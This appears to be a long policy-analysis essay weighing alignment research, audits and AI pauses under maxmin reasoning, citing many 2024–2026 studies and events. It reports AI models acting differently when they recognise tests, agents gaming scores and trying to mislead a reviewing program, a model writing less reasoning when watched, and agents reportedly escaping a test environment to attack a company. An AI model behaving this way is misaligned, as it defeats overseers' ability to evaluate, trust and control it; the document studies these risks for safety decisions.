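The rule forbids the two middle rows but allows both the first and the last, which give opposite answers. However, a director who is strict about everything has very little ambiguity left and might as well maximise expected utility. People turn to maxmin because they want to allow for possibilities that they think unlikely, so they have already chosen the lenient standard for p and have to accept the last row. They would also have to widen the range for b, which the table keeps at 500.

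A standard can be too lenient to be useful. If the director admits every value that nobody can prove impossible, the range for p extends to 1, the lowest effect of research is zero or negative, and the audits might do harm, so no grant beats leaving the money unspent. If she instead admits only probabilities based on past frequencies, she excludes the high values of p that the cautious case for research requires.

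A workable standard lies between these. It might require a worked-out route from present conditions to the outcome, one that some well-informed people still accept after hearing the criticisms. The fears that safety research will help dangerous systems pass their tests and that it will advance AI capabilities both describe such routes. We then need evidence on alignment research to judge how seriously to take these fears and how large the harm could be.

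Portfolio reports that 72 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more AI safety research, so most of them presumably expect it to help. But only a minority, the 26 per cent, supports a p of 0.25 or more. If a director raises the top of her range for p because of that minority, she can't rely on the majority to set the bottom of her range for e. She also can't assume that the remaining 28 per cent expect safety research to backfire, since they may think that current efforts are about right. A future survey could ask directly how much a given programme would lower the danger, and whether it might raise it.

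### Whether dangers deserve a looser standard

The best objection to the rule is that we could get evidence about effects that we can't get about hazards. Nobody can collect a sample of AI catastrophes, so it is unreasonable to demand data on how often they occur. But researchers can try out a safety method before anyone relies on it, so if it did harm, somebody should have noticed. Similarly, a homeowner takes the risk of fire seriously even though her house has never burned, but she would want evidence before believing that smoke alarms start fires, because millions are in use and people would have noticed.

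This is right about smoke alarms, and the rule can allow for it. The director can exclude an effect or a danger from her set if people have looked for it where it would have shown up and have not found it, whatever the original argument for including it. But measuring e directly would require many worlds, some with the research and some without. Researchers can test something narrower, such as whether a method detects a fault they have planted in a current system, which gives evidence about one step towards a lower p.

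The evidence about the hazard is also far from complete. According to SMARTmania, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face, with about 700 agents taking part. The incident makes some routes to a loss of control more credible, but we can't derive a value of p from it.

Even if effects were much easier to test than dangers, that would not strengthen the case for research whose effects nobody has tested. We don't assume that a new drug works because no one has reported side effects. A director who insists on data about effects must also insist on it for the 0.04, and if there is none, she can't rule out an effect of zero. The objection has more force for bias audits, because an audit law is supposed to change things that people can count within a few years. She can reasonably ask for data before she allows for either a large benefit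 or a serious backfire.

Overlooking a catastrophe is much worse than wasting a grant, but that doesn't justify a looser standard for dangers than for backfires. L already includes how bad a catastrophe would be, and a research programme that backfires makes a catastrophe more likely. In the running example, a backfire can do eight times as much harm as the audits prevent, so anyone who loosens the standard for dangers because the stakes are high has the same reason to loosen it for that backfire.

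## Setting the range for alignment research

Safety researchers usually evaluate a new method by counting how often a model misbehaves in tests with and without it. The director instead needs to know e, the proportion by which a research programme lowers the probability of catastrophe. In the running example, research beats audits under maxmin only if she can exclude every e below 0.0025. Nobody has measured e, so she has to use test results and the history of the field to work out which values she can exclude.

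### From a test score to the probability of a catastrophe

A training method that halves the rate at which a model lies in a test lowers p only if five other things are also true.

- The test measures lying in general, not just the kind of lie it contains.
- The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
- The method also works on the much more capable systems that could cause a catastrophe.
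- Developers use the method, and later training doesn't undo it.
- Fewer lies make a catastrophe less likely, even though a single undetected failure might be enough to cause one.

If each of these steps preserved only half of the benefit, e would still be about 0.016, six times the break-even value. So most of the benefit measured in the test could be lost in the real world without changing the director's choice. But the fractions preserved at each step multiply, so if any one step might preserve nothing, the lowest value of e is zero. The lowest value is negative if good test scores might persuade a developer to release a dangerous system instead of holding it back.

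The top of the range is limited too, because people could still misuse obedient systems even if research completely solved misalignment, and because one grant pays for only a small part of the field. If all alignment research halved p, and a grant that paid for a fiftieth of it were credited with an average share of the reduction, e would be 0.01. The 0.10 at the top of the running example therefore assumes an unusually successful programme. The top of the range doesn't affect a maxmin chooser, who considers only the lowest e.

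### Training against known failures

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from its training, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

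However, the model's written reasoning often showed that it had recognised a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that a lack of it made them more common, so they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement. In the most extreme case, the training would have taught the model nothing except to behave well when it notices a test. If it noticed 97 per cent of the tests and otherwise behaved as before, its rate of covert actions would fall to 0.4 per cent in the tests and stay at 13 per cent everywhere else. Nobody has shown that this is the case, but a maxmin director needs a reason to rule it out.

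Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered more kinds of failure, ten in all, and had AI agents do the research. The failures included deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor, and then tried to improve the score.

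Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each failure. On each benchmark, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

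For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case, they also appeared in open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Methods the agents tuned on only one benchmark did not carry over to others, which suggests that a programme with a single measure of success deserves less trust. The improvements were far from complete. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

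Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal because the humans had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it overstates how well their method works. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150, so a grant could now pay for many more attempts at failures that researchers know how to measure.

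In another experiment, the agent was less capable than the model it was trying to align. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent in the provocative conversations. The released version, which had the full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

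These results give the director reason to believe that training can change behaviour beyond the tests used to develop it, and in somewhat larger models. They give her less evidence about the remaining steps. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They point out that the agents cannot work on a failure if nobody has built a benchmark for it, perhaps because it was too rare or too minor in weaker models. Some failures may appear only when a system works on a task for days, so researchers could make only a few attempts at fixing them. The failures that matter most for p may well be of these kinds.

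### What safety benchmarks measure

A model can also do better on a safety benchmark because it has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best captured the differences between the models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

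| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
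| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing. The correlations suggest that problems like those in the top three rows will shrink as models improve, so research on them would change little in the long run. They don't show that any particular safety research made models more capable. Problems like those in the bottom two rows tend to grow as models improve, so research has more to contribute there, but research that also made models more capable would tend to worsen the problems it was meant to reduce.

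The models in that analysis are now old, but newer results also fail to show that safety comes with capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more knowledge were less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, although the link was weaker in a larger group. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and slightly lower on avoiding harm.

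It is also unclear how far safety benchmarks measure a common property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability rank models in similar orders, whereas tests meant to measure the same safety concept often don't. Success on one of these safety tests is therefore weak evidence about the others, though the tests aren't necessarily bad, since some safety concepts may have several parts. Scores can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that on one benchmark, a program that answers "unsafe" to every question would score higher than five of the 21 models they tested, although all five could tell safe from unsafe behaviour to some extent.

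Knowing what is safe doesn't guarantee acting on it, either. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), several research groups have found that AI agents recognise an action as unsafe and carry it out anyway. A director who reads that a programme improved safety by some percentage should therefore ask whether the test measured knowledge or behaviour, and whether using a larger model would have produced as large a gain without the programme.

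### When safety research speeds up AI

The best-known case of capabilities spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they would rate highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He meant it as a first step towards methods for supervising systems whose actions people can't easily judge. At the time, most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical.

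RLHF worked, and OpenAI applied it in its products, including as part of the training of ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months of its release. A method that researchers had developed for safety had also helped make a commercial product that drew money and competitors into AI.

Christiano thinks the benefits of RLHF outweighed the harm of speeding up AI, because researchers find it hard to work on difficult alignment problems before they have solved the basic ones, and several of the more ambitious proposals use the same techniques. He also doubts the harm was large, since companies could have got much of the same usefulness by training models to imitate good answers, and someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He guesses "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.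 He adds that slower progress now might lead to faster and more abrupt progress later, with less time to study systems that are close to dangerous.

One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less successful GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano answered that OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, and that the convenient chat format had mattered more. The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that he thought it commercially unusable. Other commenters suspected that Microsoft had just trained it poorly. The argument did not settle how much RLHF had contributed, because nobody could rerun history without it.

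They did narrow their disagreement about the size of the effect. Christiano estimated that the whole ChatGPT release accelerated AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. To compare such estimates with the benefits of research, the director needs to know how much danger is added if powerful AI arrives earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that bringing it forward by a year adds one percentage point to p. The table shows the resulting spillover and the lowest e at which the research would match the audits if p is 0.20.

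| Powerful AI arrives earlier by | Harm from spillover, in units | Effect needed to tie with audits |
|---|---|---|
| No time at all | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 3 days | 82 | 0.0029 |
| 4 weeks | 769 | 0.0063 |
| 16 weeks | 3,077 | 0.0179 |

Research with a known effect of 0.04 would beat the audits in every row, even with the critic's highest figure. The disagreement matters only if the director can vouch for just a small effect. ChatGPT was also an exceptional product, and most safety research will never speed up AI by even a day. But the estimates leave out the race that ChatGPT drew Microsoft and Google into. This worried the critic more than the lost weeks, because he expected more competitors to make regulation harder.

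Another commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner does make a difference, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit, not just point out that there is some harm. Both points are right, but his appeal to what others would have done reduces the benefit as well as the harm. If RLHF would have arrived two years later without him, he is responsible for bringing both the safety research and the commercial use forward by two years. A director who discounts a programme's spillover because others would soon have caused it has to discount e for the same reason.

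### Postponing a failure until it is worse

Safety research could also backfire without making AI more capable. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They argue that safety measures may likewise delay an AI failure without preventing it, and so make it worse. Their argument needs four premises.

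1. AI will at some point fail badly, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

They give three reasons for thinking that failure can't be avoided forever. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety requires precise control, whereas even a random use of great power can do enormous damage. And if AI also helps build the safeguards, the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate, so danger will sometimes be ahead.

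These reasons make failure likely over a long enough period, but not certain. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first year and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. If instead fallible people and devices kept the risk from ever falling below 0.1 per cent a year, failure would eventually be certain, but there could still be an even chance of avoiding it for almost seven centuries. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne later defended other challenges to the hope that alignment will succeed, in a reply to critics. But the argument about chalk doesn't depend on failure being certain. If the later failure would be a hundred times as bad as the early one, postponement is a bad trade even if it leaves only a 2 per cent chance of the later one.

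The second premise is weaker, because it lets the first failure stand for everything that follows. A climber who falls from four feet may get up and climb again. If AI causes a small disaster because nobody did the safety research, developers may carry on and cause a catastrophe as well. Suppose the early disaster costs 10,000 units and the catastrophe a million. Without the research, the early disaster happens and a catastrophe follows with probability g. With it, the early disaster doesn't happen, but a catastrophe does with probability f. The research is then harmful only if

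f × 1,000,000 > 10,000 + g × 1,000,000,

which means that f has to exceed g by more than one percentage point. So the early disaster would have to make people a good deal safer than the research does.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this objection. If a terrorist is going to attack a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village, we should save it, even though the first attack to succeed will then be a larger one. They reply that we can't be sure a later AI catastrophe would happen regardless, and that a small disaster might lead people to prevent a bigger one. This is possible, and some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected warning events to have that effect. But it is a claim about how governments and companies react to accidents, and the image of the climber doesn't support it.

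The third premise doesn't fit all safety work equally well. A method that stops small, visible failures and leaves the large ones resembles chalk. A test that reveals a danger may persuade a developer to stop, so the first failure would come at a lower level of power or not at all. A forum reply to *AI Safety* objects that the paper overlooks the proposal to pause or halt development, which would also stop the rise in power. *AI Safety* does exempt ordinary measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, and it accepts that handles fixed to the rock might be worth providing because they can both prevent falls and soften them.

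Competition could produce a similar result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high, so research that lowers the risk might restart a race. For example, if each new generation of AI carries a 5 per cent risk and the firms stop after two generations, the total risk is just under 10 per cent. If research cuts the risk to 2 per cent per generation and the firms then build ten, the total is about 18 per cent. This example assumes that the firms would otherwise have stopped, and the recent behaviour of AI companies gives only limited support for that.

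### False assurance

Research might also convince developers that a dangerous system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility for a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. It focuses on research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that nobody notices, rather than on sabotage by the AI or failures that the researchers recognize. Bowkis and colleagues think such errors are likely because alignment involves many loosely defined tasks whose results people can't check reliably. Researchers who don't realize that they have failed will tell the developer to go ahead instead of warning of the danger.

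Chen and colleagues found cheating that shows how such errors might arise. They confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods they reported came from these 39 attempts, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The agents also worked on problems with clear scores, whereas Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with problems that have none.

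Whether a flawed test does harm depends on what the developer would have done without it. Suppose a developer would release a dangerous system with a probability of 60 per cent if they had no test, 90 per cent if the system passed one, and zero if it failed. A test that catches half of all dangerous systems lowers the chance that a dangerous system is released from 60 to 45 per cent, but a test that catches only a fifth raises it to 72 per cent. A test has to catch more than a third of dangerous systems to reduce this chance. But if the developer would release the system with a probability of 90 per cent even without a test, any test that catches some dangerous systems is an improvement.

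So false assurance is a danger mainly where developers are cautious enough to wait for evidence and the evidence is poor. Christiano similarly responds to the fear that RLHF hides problems by saying he expects that, without RLHF, people would cover up the same problems in cruder ways rather than look for deeper solutions. If he is right, RLHF has done little to reduce caution. But a bad test can do more harm as developers base more release decisions on tests.

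### Which research has a lowest effect above zero

The table gives a rough judgement for each of five kinds of work. An effect counts if someone has described a credible way it could happen.

| Kind of research | How it might raise the danger | Lowest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Making systems more helpful and easier to direct | Powerful AI arrives sooner, with more competitors | Negative |
| Training against failures that tests can detect | Systems learn to pass, and developers release them | Negative |
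| Automated research that people can't check | Convincing errors lead to a release | Negative |
| Building examples of dangerous behaviour to study | The examples may require new capabilities | Around zero |
| Monitoring systems that developers already use | Developers give a monitored system more freedom | Positive, under conditions |

The case for a positive lower bound is strongest for monitoring because it doesn't depend on the system having good aims. A monitor checks the system's actions and raises an alarm or blocks them, and researchers can measure how often it works by having another AI attempt forbidden actions. Suppose at least a tenth of the danger comes from actions that a monitor could stop. Suppose also that developers responsible for at least a fifth of that danger would adopt the new monitor, and that it would stop at least three in ten of the attempts that existing monitors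 miss. Then e is at least 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.006. At that lower bound and a p of 0.20, the research saves 1,200 units, 700 more than the audits.

These figures are invented, and if the director can't exclude zero for any one of them, the lowest effect is again zero. If the developers who adopt the monitor account for only a twentieth of that danger, e falls to 0.0015, and the audits become the better choice. The calculation also assumes that developers don't respond to the monitor by giving the system more freedom. The director could make that response less likely by funding monitors for uses that developers have already approved, and by asking them to agree in advance on how they will respond to an alarm.

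She can improve the prospects of training research in a similar way. Someone other than the developer could keep a set of tests secret, repeat them after later training, and check whether the model behaves differently when it has no sign that it is being tested. An agreement not to release a model on good results alone would limit the harm from false assurance. These measures would give her grounds to raise the lowest e from a negative value to about zero, though they would not show that the research lowers p. In the running example, research would then fall short of the audits by 500 units instead of 4,500.

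### Whether research backfires where the danger is greatest

One reason research might backfire where p is high, already included in the running example, is that it could give false assurance about systems that behave well only in tests. The study of o3 makes this harder to rule out, since the model took covert actions more often when it was less aware of being tested. The argument about postponed failure is another reason research might backfire where p is high, because it applies most strongly where a later catastrophe is hard to avoid.

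The effect of spillover is less closely tied to the danger. An earlier arrival of powerful AI may raise p by about as much whether p is high or low. Spillover alone is therefore most likely to make a programme harmful on balance where p is low, and that case matters little under maxmin.

The director therefore has to keep the combination of a high p and a negative e in her range for any programme that succeeds by getting systems to pass tests. She can drop it for a monitor that developers add to a system they would have used anyway, if the monitor has caught planted attacks by systems that were trying to evade it. That evidence covers the case she fears, in which the system is dangerous and knows that it is being watched.

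## Setting the range for pauses and slowdowns

A monitor acts on a dangerous system that a developer has already built. A pause stops developers from building one for a while, so it works even if nobody knows how to control such a system. But unless the pause is permanent, developers will still build the system, and if nothing else has changed by then, p is the same as before. The effect of a pause therefore depends on what people do with the extra time, including people whom the pause doesn't bind.

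The word "pause" covers very different measures. In a company pause, one developer postpones a training run while its rivals continue. In a coordinated slowdown, several companies slow their development, by agreement or because a government requires it. A binding international halt stops the training of more capable systems in every country that could do it, and inspectors check compliance.

Most proposals concern the middle kind. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause whenever a model fails. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer the US government four options in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals.

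- Companies must use all their computing power to serve customers, which amounts to a pause.
- They must use at least 70 per cent of it for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish.
- They may do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Outside assessors keep each company below a set level of risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

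### The 2023 argument that a pause would backfire

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development. Belrose replied in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would make catastrophe more likely, partly by sending alignment research into a "winter" in which plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy because no new evidence could refute them. Other critics expected progress to come in one burst when the pause ended. They also pointed out that the most careful companies would be the most likely to obey.

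Supporters answered that a temporary pause would give governments time to agree on stronger international rules. Belrose thought a global pause highly unlikely, and asked whether a temporary pause that failed to lead to one would be worse than no pause. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, wanted a multilateral agreement to pause large training runs. Such an agreement would address the worry that only careful companies would pause, but only if the other countries signed. The two sides were partly judging different measures, although Belrose also opposed a global pause.

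The prediction of a winter looks weaker now than it did in 2023, because researchers have much more to study. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues used to find alignment methods could also keep working during a pause on new training. But the prediction is still somewhat plausible for failures that appear only in systems more capable than today's, since nobody could observe those until the pause ended.

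### What a year of safety research is worth

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. The reduction depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows what follows from different answers. It models the period in which a leading company goes from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The inputs are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which puts the probability of catastrophe over the period at 75 per cent and estimates that outside risk assessment would cut it to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that cut as the result of a 12-month pause at the start,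 and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger to achieve it.

So the pause's large benefit, an e of about 0.47, is an assumption of the model. We can use Gan's equation to try less hopeful ones. If research were half as productive, the same pause would lower the probability only to 57 per cent. If it achieved nothing, the probability would rise slightly, to 76 per cent, because the world would spend an extra year with the system that the company already had. (These figures leave out any growth in computing power during the pause.)

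A pause also doesn't guarantee more safety research. In the model, a company that gives all its computing power to customers learns about safety at half its usual speed. If it moves the computing power freed by the pause into safety research, it learns about 2.2 times as fast as usual, even though safety research gets eleven times its usual share. Gan assumes these diminishing returns, but they are a reasonable guess for a field short of ideas and people as well as computing power.

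Time for evaluation helps only if the results affect what the developer does next. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company that they couldn't say whether it was safe.

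Governments may not use the time well either. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argued that when AI seems to stop improving, politicians lose interest in regulating it and begin to distrust the people who warned them. He was writing about natural plateaus, though, and a government that had just imposed a pause would presumably pay more attention, at least at first.

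### Computing power that piles up during a pause

Chip factories keep running during a pause in training. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months, so a company that waits a year has four times as much when it resumes. Critics of pauses call this a computing overhang, and fear that companies would use the extra capacity at once and produce a sudden jump in capability.

In Gan's model, the jump lowers the risk. Having a powerful system in the world adds risk every month, and each step to a more powerful system adds risk that depends on the size of the step, not its speed. A company with more computing power spends fewer months at each of the later, more dangerous levels. A 12-month pause at the start therefore helps even if the year's safety research achieves nothing. If the research achieves nothing, a pause that begins after month 12.8 does harm, because the company would be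 waiting with a system that is already dangerous.

The next table compares this early pause with two of the AI Futures Project's other options, assuming that safety research achieves nothing. Gan sets each rule so that no level of capability arrives more than a year late when research is as productive as the worked example implies. The last two columns show Gan's results rescaled to the highest p in the running example.

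| Measure | Probability of catastrophe, from 75% | From 20% | e, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause near the start | 70% | 17.7% | 0.11 |
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 80% | 23.1% | −0.15 |
| AI research only with older models | 92% | 33.1% | −0.66 |

The restriction to older models does worst because it slows progress most towards the end, when the most dangerous systems are already in use. A director who can't rule out that safety research is useless would have to make the lowest estimate of this kind of slowdown's effect strongly negative.

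The positive figure for the early pause assumes that a fast rise in AI capabilities is no more dangerous than a slow rise of the same size. People who worry about an overhang reject this assumption because they think testers and institutions couldn't keep up. Gan acknowledges that faster catching up could add risk if danger rose more than in proportion to speed. No pause has lasted long enough for anyone to observe what happens afterwards, so the lowest effect of an early pause could be positive or negative.

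For short pauses, the more immediate problem is that developers make up most of the lost time. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model's pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of this and two related measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The table's last column uses the same illustrative assumption as the discussion of capabilities spillover, that a one-year difference in when powerful AI arrives changes p by one percentage point.

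| Measure | Median delay | Harm prevented, in units |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | 55 to 82 |
| Waiting 14 days before a new model may help with AI research | 2 to 4 weeks | 380 to 770 |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | 2 to 5 months | 1,700 to 4,200 |

Audits save 500 units, so on this assumption a measure has to delay powerful AI by about 18 days to match them. Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. The third generously assumes that, from January 2027, the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. All the estimates are medians of wide ranges, so a maxmin chooser can't use them as they stand, but they show that delaying one training run may do little to delay anything else.

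### Who moves ahead in the meantime

If American companies slow down, developers elsewhere may catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't learn from American work. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, for example, and buy datasets that have become cheaper. An American slowdown would leave them with less to copy, so they would slow down too. The author concludes that restrictions on American developers would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

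This argument is plausible, but its numbers are uncertain. They combine a calculation based on China's smaller supply of computing power with an estimate of how much copying makes up for the shortfall, and there is little evidence for that estimate.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a second model with similar assumptions. In it, a country six months behind, which gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's work, needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. By the 12-month figure, the United States could take one of Amodei's extra years on its own without falling behind, but a second would put another country in front.

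Losing the lead raises p only if the new leader is more dangerous. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If the follower races, a cap on monthly risk and a restriction to older models both make the leading country safer but the world less safe. Both rules hold the leader back late in the period, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. A domestic regulator that measured only the risk from its own country's companies would count both rules as successes.

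Rivals within one country are even closer to each other. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that pauses for that long may lose its lead. Amodei thinks a responsible company's influence is worth keeping. He tells new recruits to let the firms they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those firms then take more interest in the practices.

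*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* accepts that this happens, but adds that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race, and that a company can set an example from second place. On that view, the world loses little when a careful company falls a few months behind. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal.

Users as well as developers can move elsewhere to avoid restrictions. In the model described in RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026), measures that make supervised access to AI more expensive can backfire by driving people to unsupervised channels. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the downsides, and they want any measure to avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.

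### Secret work under a treaty

A treaty that bound every capable country would remove open competitors but not the danger of a secret one. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, halt development in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres in the meantime.

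In Gan's model, such a treaty can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the halt, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to pass the frozen frontier. The other country has less time to respond and has to monitor more closely. The country that is behind could catch up in 12 months at the start of the halt, but in 5.7 months two years later.

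With Gan's illustrative numbers, cooperation is possible for 18.9 months. This rises to 25.5 months if both countries also do safety research that the other can verify, and to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation isn't possible even at the start. All these periods are well short of the five years in Plan A. The calculation uses assumed national payoffs and treats the growth of computing power as given. A treaty that also limited the number of new chips should last longer, though its inspectors would have more to check.

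Even when cooperation is possible, it isn't the only stable outcome. If each country expects the other to race, both race.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate pause.

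In September, Amodei published his essay arguing for an extra year or two. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with other governments. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that he did not mean companies should stop training models, and that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him.

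Neither the United States nor China, the two governments that matter most, was willing to slow down. President Trump refused because China might overtake the United States, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

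In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, would make the six-week delay and try the 14-day wait. He asked for a law imposing the 60-to-90-day wait on every leading company, though he still considered a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than a hundred others. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

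Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had already mentioned the delay in October, in its stock market listing documents. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the author believes Anthropic did postpone something. Meanwhile, its products came out as usual.

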